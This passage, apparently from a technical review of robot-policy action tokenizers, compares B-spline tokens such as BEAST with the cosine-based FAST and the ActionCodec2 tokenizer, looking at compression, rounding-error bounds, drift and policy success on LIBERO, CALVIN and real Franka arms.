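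In Charge Earphone, the spline completed all stages as often as plain chunks did, but it reached only 69 of the 120 stages scored across all trials, against 88 for plain chunks. The gap arose at the wall socket, where the robot has to push in a plug. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the smooth representation, which loses some accuracy by using fewer parameters. They conclude that a task with contact throughout would need such a tight fit that little compression would remain.

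The effect of delay is clearer in simulation. Without delay, the spline beat plain chunks by 8.2 points on LIBERO-Plus and 4.4 on RoboCasa. With a delay of eight steps, its lead fell to 2.7 and 0.6 points, even with JP-RTC, the better method of joining spline chunks. When Guo and colleagues matched parameters instead, the spline did worse than plain chunks on both benchmarks.

### Refitting the start of the curve

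*ABPolicy* joins chunks by solving a small least-squares problem after each prediction. The policy uses flow matching to generate continuous control points for a cubic spline with evenly spaced knots. Each predicted chunk covers 40 steps, and the first eight lie in the past. By the time the prediction is ready, the robot has executed actions that may differ from those first steps. The least-squares step adjusts the first few control points so that the curve fits the executed actions, and leaves the later ones as predicted. Because B-splines have local support, the change affects only the early part of the chunk.

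Fitting eight past actions constrains the curve's slope and curvature as well as its position, while BEAST's single pinned point constrains only position. But a least-squares fit with a few free control points only approximates those actions, so it cannot guarantee continuity, although Yang, Jing and colleagues say it does.

In their own tests on a block-stacking task, refitting reduced the jitter at the seams from 0.0170 to 0.0097 but did not eliminate it. For a version trained to predict only future actions, jitter fell less, from 0.0220 to 0.0180, so refitting evidently works much better when the policy has learned to continue from the recent past. Success also rose from 60% to 85% with past actions included, though 20 trials per setting leave considerable uncertainty.

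Joining chunks well also lets the robot keep moving while it computes, instead of pausing for about 90 milliseconds at each prediction. On three tasks with objects on a rotating platform, continuous movement raised the average success rate by 18 percentage points over the same policy with pauses. On four tasks with stationary objects, success barely changed, but the robot finished 14% sooner on average.

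Yang, Jing and colleagues also compared the smoothness of splines and raw actions on a six-joint arm. With splines, the 95th percentile of acceleration fell from 7.13 to 3.06. Joints changed direction 29% less often, though two of them showed little or no improvement. The abstract reports a reduction in jerk, but these figures measure acceleration and changes of direction.

No comparison of measured jerk between spline tokens and DCT tokens has turned up in the literature. *ABPolicy* includes the DCT in its test of reconstruction error but not in its test of smoothness. Han and colleagues show smoother motion by drawing the gripper's path over video frames. In two of Zhou and colleagues' toy-kitchen tasks, a jerky movement could halve a subtask's score, so smoothness affected the comparison with FAST, but they do not report it separately. A useful test would train the same model with each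 tokenizer and measure jerk separately within chunks and where chunks meet.

### Stitching chunks after prediction

A robot can also use a spline to join chunks without representing its actions as splines. *EATR-Stereo* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controls a humanoid with a policy that predicts ordinary chunks of 30 continuous actions. When a new chunk arrives, the program keeps the actions the robot has already committed to. It then replaces a short window with a cubic B-spline and leaves the rest of the new chunk unchanged. The spline matches the action and velocity of the old motion at its start and those of the new chunk at its end.

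The blending spline matches the slope where chunks meet, which BEAST's pin does not. It operates on decoded actions, so it needs no retraining and would work equally well on chunks decoded from FAST tokens. However, the path inside the blending window does not come from the policy. The spline could cut a corner that the policy's own actions would have gone around, or soften the beginning of a precise movement. Wu and colleagues blend over eight steps and use the same stitching for every policy they compare on the humanoid, so their results do not show how much it helps.

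## Compression and reconstruction error

Allowing a larger reconstruction error lets any tokenizer use fewer tokens, so a compression ratio means little without the error. The published ratios for FAST and BEAST also come from different robots, chunk lengths and control frequencies. The two methods differ much less in bits per second of motion than in compression ratio.

### Token counts and bits

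The published compression ratios compare each tokenizer with per-step binning. Pertsch and colleagues measured FAST's average token count on one-second chunks from four datasets. BEAST's token counts are the number of control points multiplied by the number of action dimensions, based on the settings Zhou and colleagues list for their experiments.

A token from a larger vocabulary can carry more information, so the table also converts tokens to bits. A BEAST token has 256 possible values, which takes 8 bits, and a FAST token has 1,024, which takes 10. These are upper limits on the average information per token, which is lower when some tokens occur more often than others.

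| Tokenizer and data | Chunk | Dimensions | Tokens with binning | Tokens | Ratio | Bits | Bits per dimension per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST, BridgeV2 | 1 s at 5 Hz | 7 | 35 | 20 | 1.75 | 200 | 29 |
| FAST, DROID | 1 s at 15 Hz | 7 | 105 | 29 | 3.6 | 290 | 41 |
| FAST, table bussing | 1 s at 20 Hz | 7 | 140 | 28 | 5 | 280 | 40 |
| FAST, shirt folding | 1 s at 50 Hz | 14 | 700 | 53 | 13.2 | 530 | 38 |
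| BEAST, LIBERO | 20 steps | 7 | 140 | 70 | 2 | 560 | 80 |
| BEAST, real Franka | 1 s at 20 Hz | 8 | 160 | 40 | 4 | 320 | 40 |
| BEAST-F, toy kitchen | 2.3 s at 35 Hz | 8 | 640 | 120 | 5.3 | 960 | 52 |
| BEAST-D, toy kitchen | 2.3 s at 35 Hz | 8 | 640 | 80 | 8 | 640 | 35 |

The LIBERO row assumes 20 steps per second, the rate that *ActionCodec2* gives. At 10 steps per second, the other rate used for this benchmark, the last figure would be 40.

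The ratios range from 1.75 to 13.2, but most figures in the last column lie between 29 and 52. Binning uses 8 bits per dimension at every step, so its rate per dimension rises from 40 bits per second at 5 Hz to 400 at 50 Hz. A high ratio therefore mostly reflects a high control frequency. FAST needs about 20 to 30 tokens per arm for a second of motion at any of these frequencies. Pertsch and colleagues take this as a sign that it tracks the complexity of the movement.

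BEAST's 20-fold compression comes from the one-dimensional toy task, where five tokens replace the 100 samples in one second of motion at 100 Hz. The real Franka policies also use five control points per dimension per second, but their compression is only 4-fold because the robot runs at 20 Hz.

FAST uses 28 tokens for one second of table bussing, fewer than the 40 BEAST uses for one second of the real Franka tasks, although both come to 40 bits per dimension. FAST's byte-pair encoding reduces the number of passes through the network in autoregressive decoding, but the model has to predict each token from a larger vocabulary.

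### How much error the rounding adds

For BEAST, the part of the error that comes from rounding has a simple limit. At any point u on the path,

|Σₙ Bₙ(u)(cₙ − ĉₙ)| ≤ Σₙ Bₙ(u)|cₙ − ĉₙ| ≤ maxₙ |cₙ − ĉₙ|

where ĉₙ is the rounded control point. The first inequality holds because the basis functions are never negative, and the second because they sum to one. With 256 values evenly spaced from −1 to 1, no control point moves by more than 1/255, or 0.0039, so no point on the path does either. The mean squared error from rounding is then at most 0.000015.

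With FAST's usual multiplier of 10, rounding changes each cosine coefficient by at most 0.05. If the DCT is orthonormal, as in the formula given earlier, it preserves sums of squares. For a chunk of H steps,

(1/H) Σₜ (aₜ − âₜ)² = (1/H) Σₖ (Cₖ − Ĉₖ)² ≤ 0.05² = 0.0025

The actual error is usually smaller, because most coefficients that round to zero were already close to zero. In the earlier eight-step example of a joint turning, the mean squared error is about 0.0004.

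The average error can be small even when the error at one step is large. In a 20-step chunk, if every coefficient is off by 0.05 and all the errors shift one action in the same direction, that action is off by about 0.2, a tenth of the full range. This is very unlikely, but FAST does not prevent it.

| Tokenizer | Error from the basis | Largest rounding error at one step | Largest mean squared rounding error |
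|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step binning, 256 bins | none | 0.0039 | 0.000015 |
| BEAST, 256 values from −1 to 1 | depends on the motion | 0.0039 | 0.000015 |
| FAST, multiplier 10, 20 steps | none | about 0.2 | 0.0025 |

BEAST rounds much more finely than FAST, but this does not make it more accurate overall, because most of its error comes from the limited number of control points. Zhou and colleagues choose that number using a threshold of 0.01, which is a rule of thumb for measured error, whereas FAST's 0.0025 is an upper limit that holds for any motion. FAST could guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with a multiplier of 5 instead of 10, which would leave fewer non-zero coefficients to encode.

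If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, BEAST also uses more bits for rounding than necessary. With 32 values per control point instead of 256, the mean squared rounding error would be at most 0.001. Each control point would take 5 bits, so one token from a vocabulary of 1,024 could encode two control points, and the LIBERO policies would use 35 tokens per chunk instead of 70.

In their comparison of token counts, Pertsch and colleagues describe FAST and binning as similarly accurate. But binning appears to be more accurate at these settings, since even FAST's error of 0.0004 in the easy joint turn is over 25 times binning's maximum error. Part of FAST's compression therefore comes from less accurate reconstruction.

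The more informative test varies each method's settings and plots reconstruction error against token count on six datasets. It does not include splines, but it does include a learned tokenizer based on finite scalar quantization, in which a neural network compresses the action chunk into a few rounded numbers. The learned tokenizer was more efficient when a rough reconstruction was enough, but FAST improved much more as the number of tokens grew.

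### Fixed and variable length

BEAST's fixed-length token sequences suit parallel decoding because each placeholder always stands for the same control point. One could pad every FAST string to a maximum length, but the model would still have to predict the twelfth token without information about which coefficients the first eleven cover.

A fixed length uses more tokens than necessary for simple movements. If a seven-dimensional arm holds still for 20 steps, BEAST with ten control points produces the same seven tokens ten times. FAST produces at most seven non-zero coefficients followed by 133 zeros, which byte-pair encoding can merge into a few tokens. BEAST's repetition also means that during slow motion, an autoregressive model can predict most tokens by repeating the one seven places earlier, which is a milder form of the copying problem in binning.

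A variable number of tokens makes the response time hard to predict. In a simulated real-time test on LIBERO, *ActionCodec2* measured how long each policy took to deliver its first action. For FAST, the median was 0.9 seconds, but one request in ten took more than 4.1 seconds. For *OAT*, which uses a fixed number of tokens, the median was 0.66 seconds, and 99% of requests took less than 0.8 seconds.

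### Compressing a spline further

A spline tokenizer can also produce token sequences of variable length if it merges its tokens afterwards. *CubicVLA* represents each movement by a sparse set of control points, rounds them and applies byte-pair encoding. It joins the points with cubic Hermite curves, each determined by the position and slope at its two ends. The path therefore passes through its control points, unlike a B-spline. Neighbouring curves share a slope where they meet, so the velocity is continuous, but the acceleration can jump there.

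CubicVLA shortened token sequences by a factor of 15.0 on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and 34.2 on BiPlay, a dataset of two-armed manipulation. It compressed more than the alternatives on every dataset tested. At the BiPlay ratio, 700 binned tokens would become about 20, though the ratio may not hold for other datasets. *CubicVLA* reports lower reconstruction error than its baselines on LIBERO-90 and on iDP3, a humanoid dataset, but does not report this advantage on BiPlay, where its compression ratio was more than twice that on LIBERO-90.

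Policies trained on CubicVLA's tokens completed 89.4% of LIBERO-90 trials, compared with 87.8% without compression and 86.0% with a DCT tokenizer. Shortening the sequence was not enough to improve success in this test, since the DCT policy did worse than the uncompressed one.

*OmniSAT* compresses its splines with learned codes. It divides the spline's parameters into position, rotation and gripper parts and applies residual quantization to each. The tokenizer picks the closest entry from a codebook, subtracts it, and approximates the remainder with an entry from the next codebook, so early codes give a rough movement and later ones refine it. *OmniSAT* reports sequences 6.8 times shorter after training on DROID, compared with 3.6 times for FAST on the same dataset, although the two figures may not be for the same chunk length or accuracy.

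Learned codes do not have the error limit that comes with rounding each control point separately. A codebook has many entries for movements common in its training data and few for rare ones, so an unfamiliar movement can be far from its nearest code.

### Correcting the error at every step

The error limits for BEAST and FAST apply to single actions or to averages over a chunk, so the hand can still drift when actions are step-wise deltas. ActionCodec2 limits this drift by choosing each motion relative to the position the decoder has reached, so each step corrects the error left by earlier ones.

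ActionCodec2 adds the rounding error from each step to the next motion before rounding it, which keeps the errors from accumulating. Suppose the hand moves 3.4 mm in each of three steps, and the tokenizer can encode only multiples of 10 mm. If it rounded each motion separately, it would encode 0 three times, and the error would grow from 3.4 to 6.8 to 10.2 mm. ActionCodec2 encodes 0, 10 and 0 mm, which leaves errors of 3.4, −3.2 and 0.2 mm.

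The number of motions it needs depends on the robot's speed and the permitted error. If the hand can move up to b along an axis in one step and the tolerance is ε, the error before correction lies between −(b + ε) and b + ε. Each available motion can correct a stretch 2ε wide, so the tokenizer needs

N = ⌈1 + b/ε⌉

motions per axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. At 1.2 metres per second and 15 Hz, the hand moves up to 80 mm per step, and a tolerance of 5 mm requires 17 motions. Binning absolute positions over a four-metre workspace with the same tolerance would take 400 bins. *ActionCodec2* proves that no decoder that reads one symbol per step can guarantee the tolerance with fewer, even if the encoder knows the whole trajectory in advance.

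A lossless step called Set-BPE then merges motions that often occur together. It can combine any dimensions, within one step or across nearby steps, whereas ordinary byte-pair encoding merges only neighbours in a list. Set-BPE needs 6.6 to 10.7% fewer tokens on held-out data.

The tokenizer averages 8.8 tokens per second for hand motion at 15 Hz, or about 106 bits with the vocabulary of 4,096. FAST uses 29 tokens and up to 290 bits for a second of DROID at the same frequency. However, the 8.8 average was measured on the 20,000 hours of data used to fit the tokenizer, and the rate was 12.2 on a separate evaluation set. In the test of Set-BPE on unseen episodes, chunks of 20 steps took 29.8 tokens on average, which would be 22 per second at 15 Hz, not far below FAST. Tightening the tolerance from 5 mm to 1 mm also raises the rate from 8.8 to 20.7 tokens per second.

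The universal version of ActionCodec2 resamples every recording to 15 Hz before encoding it. For a robot that runs at 50 Hz, resampling discards fast detail, and the 5 mm guarantee applies only to the resampled path.

*ActionCodec2* also argues that rounding cosine coefficients is an inefficient way to guarantee a tolerance at every step, because the rounding errors can all add up at a single step, so the coefficients need finer rounding. For 20-step chunks and the arm in the example, a DCT tokenizer would need at least 1.5 more bits per step and axis than ActionCodec2's 4.1, before any merging. The proof covers every movement within the speed limit, however erratic. Real movements are mostly smooth, and FAST relies on that smoothness to save tokens, so the result is a poor guide to the average number of tokens.

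### Accurate actions, inaccurate paths

*ActionCodec2* tests how small reconstruction errors accumulate by encoding and decoding recorded LIBERO demonstrations, then replaying them on a simulated robot without visual feedback. The original recordings succeed every time. FAST reproduces individual actions to within 1 mm, but the hand drifts by about 40 mm over an episode, and 90% of the replays succeed. ActionCodec2 keeps the drift below 5 mm, and 97% of its replays succeed.

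A rough calculation can account for FAST's drift. Rounding errors in every coefficient except the lowest cancel by the end of a chunk. LIBERO allows at most 50 mm of motion per step along each axis. If FAST's normalized range of −1 to 1 corresponds to that limit, a rounding error of 0.05 in the lowest coefficient leaves the hand 11 mm off after 20 steps. Over ten chunks, independent errors of this kind along three axes would typically add up to about 35 mm.

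BEAST should drift less on the same data. Its basis can represent any constant exactly, so the residuals of an ordinary least-squares fit add up to zero over the chunk. Then only rounding shifts the final position, by at most 20 × 0.0039 × 50 mm, or about 4 mm per chunk. This is an unmeasured prediction from the formulas, and it assumes a negligible ridge penalty and no pinned starting point.

A policy sees new camera images before each chunk, so drift should harm it less than it harms a replay. The policy results only partly support this. *ActionCodec2* trained the same VLA, G0.5, with each tokenizer. The second column gives the percentage of reconstructed 20-step chunks with an error above 5 mm, and the others give success rates in percent.

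| Tokenizer | Error above 5 mm | LIBERO | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionCodec2, fitted to each benchmark | 0 | 96.9 | 90.8 | 71.8 |
| ActionCodec2, best universal version | — | 98.2 | 93.8 | 79.5 |
| BEAST | — | 95.5 | 86.5 | — |
| FAST | 48.3 | 92.8 | 86.0 | 69.7 |
| *OAT*, with as many tokens as ActionCodec2 | 87.9 | 96.4 | 19.0 | 73.2 |
| ActionCodec, a learned predecessor | 91.9 | 95.1 | 64.4 | 69.4 |
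| X-Tokenizer, also learned | 80.0 | 88.8 | 83.3 | 52.9 |

OAT and ActionCodec reconstruct actions much less accurately than FAST, yet their policies did better on LIBERO. On SimplerEnv, which simulates four tasks for a small WidowX arm, both did much worse than FAST. The best version of ActionCodec2 encodes changes in velocity and uses a vocabulary fitted to many robots. It has the same 5 mm tolerance as the version fitted to each benchmark, so reconstruction accuracy cannot explain why it scored 7.7 points higher on LIBERO-Plus. A possible explanation is that a universal vocabulary led policies to make more small, cautious movements. In a simpler universal version, rotations of less than one degree made up 42% of commands on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 16% for the version fitted to each benchmark.

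BEAST's lead over FAST on LIBERO comes mainly from the Goal suite, where it scored 94.1% against 85.4%. The two are level on SimplerEnv. G0.5 predicts tokens one after another, so BEAST presumably ran without parallel decoding. The test pads or trims any output of the wrong length instead of letting decoding fail, which helped the FAST policies somewhat.

On a real Franka arm in unfamiliar scenes, the simpler universal version of ActionCodec2 completed 73.9% of the scored stages over 50 trials, compared with 50.8% for FAST. It also responded in 50 milliseconds instead of 607, because it can release each action as soon as that action's tokens are ready. A simulated test on LIBERO isolated the effect of this early release by keeping the robot's clock running during decoding. The same trained policy succeeded in 91.0% of trials when it released actions one by one and in 73.1% when it waited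 for the whole chunk. FAST, which has to wait for the whole chunk, succeeded in 35.9%.

Releasing actions early also lets a policy use new measurements within a chunk. In tasks with randomly altered weights and friction, policies that received the arm's measured position after every action succeeded in 79.0% of trials, compared with 64.7% for those that received it only at the start of each chunk.

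BEAST could also output actions before generating all its tokens, though in larger pieces. With a cubic spline, the first span depends on four control points per dimension, so a seven-dimensional arm could start moving after 28 of its 70 tokens. Every seven tokens after that would complete another two or three steps.

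## Which representation yields more successful policies

In controlled tests, policies that predict B-spline tokens do at least as well as those that predict FAST tokens. The size of the advantage is uncertain. Measurements range from zero to 25 percentage points, and BEAST's own developers reported the largest. Comparisons between complete robot systems also show large gaps, but those systems differ in size, training data and decoding as well. None of these tests includes movement primitives.

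### Different tokenizers in one model

The fairest test of BEAST uses each tokenizer with the same vision-language model, Florence-2, without pretraining on robot data. Zhou and colleagues trained the policies on LIBERO-Long and on CALVIN ABC, which tests policies in an unfamiliar scene. The table gives success rates in percent, though the CALVIN figures appear to be the average number of instructions completed in a row, as a percentage of five.

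| Tokens and decoding | LIBERO-Long | CALVIN ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Binning, autoregressive | 30 | 28 |
| FAST, autoregressive | 84 | 46 |
| BEAST, autoregressive | 84 | 71 |
| BEAST, parallel | 86 | 88 |

When both use autoregressive decoding, BEAST and FAST tie on LIBERO-Long, but BEAST leads by 25 points on CALVIN, completing about 1.25 more instructions in a row. Parallel decoding adds 2 points to BEAST's score on LIBERO-Long and 17 on CALVIN. The tokens therefore account for about three fifths of BEAST's 42-point lead over FAST on CALVIN, and the decoding accounts for the other two fifths.

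The 25-point difference reflects more than the switch from cosines to splines, because FAST also rounds more coarsely, merges coefficients with byte-pair encoding and produces strings of varying length. In an unfamiliar scene, a policy might more often predict a string with the wrong number of coefficients. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The comparisons lack a policy that predicts FAST's coefficients in parallel, which would help to separate these explanations by showing whether the cosine basis itself is at a disadvantage. Without byte-pair encoding, FAST turns a 20-step chunk with seven dimensions into 140 coefficients in a fixed order, so a model could predict them all at once. Pertsch and colleagues found that FAST does worse without byte-pair encoding, but their policies had to generate the coefficients one at a time.

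Tuning may also have widened BEAST's lead somewhat, because its ten control points were the best of five settings tested on CALVIN ABC, the benchmark used in this comparison. Even the worst setting reached about 78% with parallel decoding, so tuning cannot explain the whole lead. On LIBERO-Long, 500 trials give each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between 84% and 86% could easily be due to chance.

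Binning is a weak baseline here. Its CALVIN score matches the score of the binned policy in the BEAST ablation, which predicts single steps instead of chunks. OpenVLA also bins single steps, but it completes 3.27 instructions in a row on CALVIN ABC, versus 1.41 for the binned Florence-2. OpenVLA has about ten times as many parameters and was pretrained on robot data, and these differences evidently matter a lot even with the same kind of tokens.

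Zhou and colleagues also compared how fast BEAST-F, π0 and the FAST version of π0 learn LIBERO-Long without robot pretraining. After 20,000 training steps, BEAST-F succeeded in about 80% of trials and π0 in about 20%. The FAST version had no success in the 30,000 steps plotted. Zhou and colleagues infer that the FAST version relies heavily on robot pretraining. But in their Florence-2 test, a policy using FAST tokens reached 84% without such pretraining, which suggests that the tokens did not cause the slow start. The rest of the model or the short training run is a more likely cause.

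### Comparisons between whole systems

BEAST-F has less than a quarter of π0's parameters and no robot pretraining, whereas π0 learned from more than 900 million time steps of robot data. Zhou and colleagues took the π0 and π0-FAST results below from earlier publications.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | LIBERO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, continuous actions | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
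| BEAST-F | 92.9 | 97.5 | 93.1 | 86.4 | 92.5 |
| π0-FAST | 96.4 | 96.8 | 88.6 | 60.2 | 85.5 |

Coming within 1.7 points of π0 is a good result for such a small model, but it is weak evidence about splines because the two systems use different language models and generate actions in different ways.

Nearly all of BEAST-F's 7-point lead over π0-FAST comes from the Long suite. On the other three suites, BEAST-F averages 94.5% and π0-FAST 93.9%. FAST scored 84% on Long when used with Florence-2, compared with 60.2% for π0-FAST. Substituting the 84% would raise π0-FAST's overall average to 91.5% and reduce the gap to one point. This mixes results from two models, so it is not a proper estimate, but it shows how much the gap depends on π0-FAST's Long score.

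FAST's results on LIBERO vary just as much in other papers. In *ActionPiece*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used FAST to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. *ELMO* (2026), which proposes a policy with learned action codes, uses a FAST version of SmolVLA, a small VLA, as one of its baselines.

| Model with FAST tokens | Source | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO average |
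|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | earlier work, quoted by Zhou and colleagues | 60.2 | 85.5 |
| Florence-2 | Zhou and colleagues | 84 | — |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Lian and colleagues | 82.6 | 92.1 |
| SmolVLA | *ELMO* | — | 83.4 |
| G0.5 | *ActionCodec2* | — | 92.8 |

The averages span more than nine points even though the tokenizer is nominally the same. That range is larger than the difference between BEAST-F and π0-FAST, so a tokenizer's score from one model cannot serve as the baseline for a different tokenizer in another model.

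Smaller models sometimes outperform large pretrained ones. On two simulated tasks for the two-armed ALOHA robot, π0 succeeded in 54% and 14% of trials, while the much smaller ACT succeeded in 83% and 21%.

### Ten trials per task on real robots

Zhou and colleagues report average scores on real Franka arms of 76.6% for the small transformer BEAST-D, 53.4% for π0, 52.9% for BEAST-F and 28.5% for FAST. The FAST average is not directly comparable with the others, which cover all seven tasks. The results chart seems to give FAST scores for only four tasks, and 28.5 is the exact mean of those four.

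| Task | FAST | π0 | BEAST-F | BEAST-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 23 | 61 | 80 | 93 |
| Sweep up trash | 38 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Load a mixer | 40 | 46 | 67 | 70 |
| Pour pellets | 13 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| *Average of these four* | 28.5 | 46.8 | 56.8 | 67.0 |
| Move a banana | — | 47 | 68 | 77 |
| Open an oven | — | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Move a pot | — | 80 | 75 | 91 |
| *Average of all seven* | — | 53.4 | 52.9 | 76.6 |

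On the four shared tasks, BEAST-F averages 28 points higher than FAST. Each task had ten trials, with partial credit for completed stages, so each four-task average has a standard error of at most 8 points. The gap between BEAST-F and FAST is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the ten-point gap between BEAST-F and π0 could be.

The cause of FAST's deficit is less clear. The FAST policy started from a pretrained checkpoint and received 40,000 further training steps, compared with 60,000 for the other three. All four policies had only 50 demonstrations per task. FAST lost much of its success in Shirai and colleagues' tests with few demonstrations but matched the continuous π0 in Pertsch and colleagues' large-scale training. The small dataset may therefore have hurt FAST more than the others.

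The rest of the model also matters a lot, as the results for BEAST-D and BEAST-F show. On the four tabletop tasks, both represented 20 steps with five control points, yet their average success rates differ by ten percentage points. On the oven door, BEAST-D succeeded every time and BEAST-F never did. That task accounts for 14 of the 24 percentage points between their overall averages.

### Tests by other groups

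BEAST also outperformed FAST in an independent comparison, but by a smaller margin than in the Florence-2 test. In *ActionCodec2*, where both ran in the autoregressive model G0.5, BEAST led by 2.7 points on LIBERO and 0.5 on SimplerEnv. No other group appears to have repeated the CALVIN comparison, where BEAST had its largest lead. *SplineWAM* compares its port of BEAST with raw action chunks rather than with FAST.

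*ELMO* includes no BEAST policy, but its baselines are relevant to interpreting the CALVIN result. These baselines are SmolVLA with its usual continuous actions, with FAST, and with EDAR, a learned tokenizer whose decoder also receives camera images. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| SmolVLA with | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | CALVIN, instructions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous actions | 85.7 | 50.2 | 3.07 |
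| FAST | 83.4 | 50.1 | 3.33 |
| EDAR | 88.6 | 54.4 | 3.32 |

FAST lowers the score slightly on LIBERO and raises it on CALVIN, so CALVIN's movements don't seem unsuitable for FAST. However, these policies trained on all four CALVIN scenes, including the test scene, while Zhou and colleagues held that scene out. FAST tokens may be harder to predict in an unfamiliar scene, or the Florence-2 version of FAST may have worked poorly for some other reason.

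### Whether accurate reconstruction predicts success

A tokenizer's reconstruction error is easy to measure before any policy exists, but the evidence supports only a rough relationship between that error and policy success. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of 22 learned tokenizers, an accurate tokenizer did not guarantee a successful policy.

To measure how much error a task tolerates, they added increasing noise to the actions of a policy that needs no tokenizer. In Robomimic, success at moving a can or fitting a square nut onto a peg began to fall at small errors, while lifting a cube tolerated far larger ones. They put the acceptable error on this benchmark at a mean absolute difference of roughly 0.04 per action.

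That limit is probably stricter than the check Zhou and colleagues recommend for choosing the number of control points. Their threshold is a mean squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 0.08 if the errors follow a normal distribution. That is twice the limit from Robomimic, assuming both use comparable scales.

Chen and colleagues also improved policies by changing how tokenizers are trained, without aiming for better reconstruction. Their method, ProAct, makes tokens easier to predict and trains the decoder to recover the right actions from slightly wrong tokens. On a real UR5 arm, policies using five tokenizers trained in the ordinary way succeeded in 56 of 300 trials. With ProAct, they succeeded in 166. In simulation, the average gain was 10 to 11 points.

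The first part lowered the policies' prediction loss by 10 to 12% in Robomimic, although it raised the reconstruction error by 7% on average. BEAST has no encoder to train in this way. Its formula already limits the error caused by one wrong token, but that does not establish how predictable its tokens are. It would be better to choose the number of control points by measuring the prediction loss for each control point as well as the fitting error, rather than the fitting error alone.

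### Keeping similar movements apart

Lian and colleagues found a closer link between accuracy and success, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 55 combinations of tokenizer and benchmark. A measure they call physical rank consistency correlated more strongly with success, at 0.68, though the difference is modest. The 55 points are not independent, because the same tokenizers recur on several benchmarks.

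Physical rank consistency measures whether a tokenizer preserves the differences between similar movements. Suppose a gripper has to reach 1 centimetre further left for one cup and 3 centimetres further for another. If the tokenizer reconstructs both reaches as almost the same average reach, each error is small, but the adjustment for each cup is lost. To calculate the measure, Lian and colleagues take each action chunk, find its 32 nearest neighbours in the data and rank them by distance. They then repeat the ranking with the reconstructed chunks and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

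The ActionPiece tokenizer adds this ordering to its training objective. The table compares it with an ordinary learned tokenizer of the same design and with two other additions to the objective. One draws the codes of similar movements together, and the other matches the change from each step to the next. Errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 10,000, and the last two columns are success rates in percent.

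| Training objective | Error | Rank consistency | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 4.06 | 0.902 | 90.9 | 60.4 |
| Similar movements drawn together | 5.09 | 0.889 | 94.3 | 63.5 |
| Step-to-step changes matched | 3.83 | 0.924 | 94.8 | 66.1 |
| ActionPiece | 3.32 | 0.953 | 94.8 | 68.8 |

ActionPiece is best or joint best on every measure, so its success does not show whether accuracy or ordering matters more. Neither explains well the results of the tokenizer in the second row, which has the worst error and the worst ordering but still beats ordinary reconstruction on both benchmarks.

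Spline tokens should preserve most differences between smooth movements. Apart from rounding, BEAST's encoding and decoding together are a linear operation. If two recorded chunks differ by d, their reconstructions differ by

Pd, where P = Φ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ

The matrix P is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a difference between two movements but never reverse its overall direction. Rounding control points between −1 and 1 changes the difference at any step by at most 0.0078. FAST's coarser rounding can distort small differences more. For example, coefficients of 0.049 and 0.051 become 0 and 0.1.

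BEAST loses fast detail, such as one gripper closing a step earlier than another. We found no published measurement of its rank consistency.

The same study offers mild support for fixed formulas in general. In the comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B, FAST beat three of the five learned tokenizers on LIBERO and four on LIBERO-Plus.

### Tokens that carry the meaning of a movement

Two other studies found that a tokenizer with a larger reconstruction error can produce a better policy. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) observed that verbs such as "push" and "flip" describe how an arm moves as well as what it achieves. They therefore trained their tokenizer, SALT, both to reconstruct actions and to produce tokens from which a frozen vision-language model can infer the instruction. They trained the same small VLA, with a half-billion-parameter language model, on each tokenizer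 and tested it in 96 simulated trials.

In *X-Tokenizer*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained their tokenizer to match features from a vision-language model. They scored policies by the share of each task completed, over ten real-world trials on each of seven tasks. Errors in the table are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Tokenizer | Reconstruction error | Success or progress |
|---|---|---|---|
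| *Lost in Reconstruction* | FAST | 0.113 | 31.2% |
| | Learned, reconstruction only | 0.080 | 42.7% |
| | SALT | 0.088 | 71.9% |
| *X-Tokenizer* | Learned, reconstruction only | 0.00815 | 69.1% |
| | FAST | 0.01446 | 73.0% |
| | X-Tokenizer | 0.01693 | 77.4% |

SALT and the plain learned tokenizer differ only in the language objective, so the 29-point gain is good evidence that policy success depends on more than reconstruction. The gain is much too large to be chance in 96 trials. Li, Jangir and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how the better-organized tokens cause the improvement, and they tested policies only in simulation.

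FAST's score of 31.2% is a poor measure of how well it can perform. It was restricted to about seven tokens for eight steps to match the other tokenizers. Pertsch and colleagues used 20 tokens for five steps of the same dataset, over four times as many per step. In *ActionCodec2*, a larger model with FAST tokens scored 86.0% on the same benchmark, SimplerEnv.

BEAST could not compete at that budget, because seven tokens would leave only one control point for each of seven dimensions. At its usual setting of 70 tokens for 20 steps, it uses 28 bits per step, compared with 7 to 8.6 in this test. All the tokenizers trained without the language objective lost information about the verb, and the loss generally grew with compression. BEAST compresses less, so it might keep more of this information, but smoothing could blur the gripper timing that helps distinguish verbs. SALT's remedy needs a tokenizer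 with trainable codes, so it does not apply directly to BEAST, but it could apply to a design such as OmniSAT, which learns codes for spline parameters.

The results from Kang and colleagues are weaker evidence about decoded tokens because their policies predict tokens only during training, to shape what the language model learns. A separate continuous module controls the robot, so reconstruction error in the tokens cannot make the arm move inaccurately. The gaps of about four points between neighbouring scores could also be due to chance, since each policy had 70 trials.

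They also tested how much small noise in the actions changes the tokens, which matters because the tokens are the training targets. They divided the number of substituted, inserted and deleted tokens by the original length. As the noise doubled from 0.004 to 0.008, this ratio rose from 0.31 to 1.45 for FAST and from 0.31 to 0.53 for their own tokenizer. FAST gets worse quickly because noise changes how byte-pair encoding groups the coefficients. BEAST's fixed length prevents this, although noise can still move its control points to neighbouring values.

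### What the benchmarks leave out

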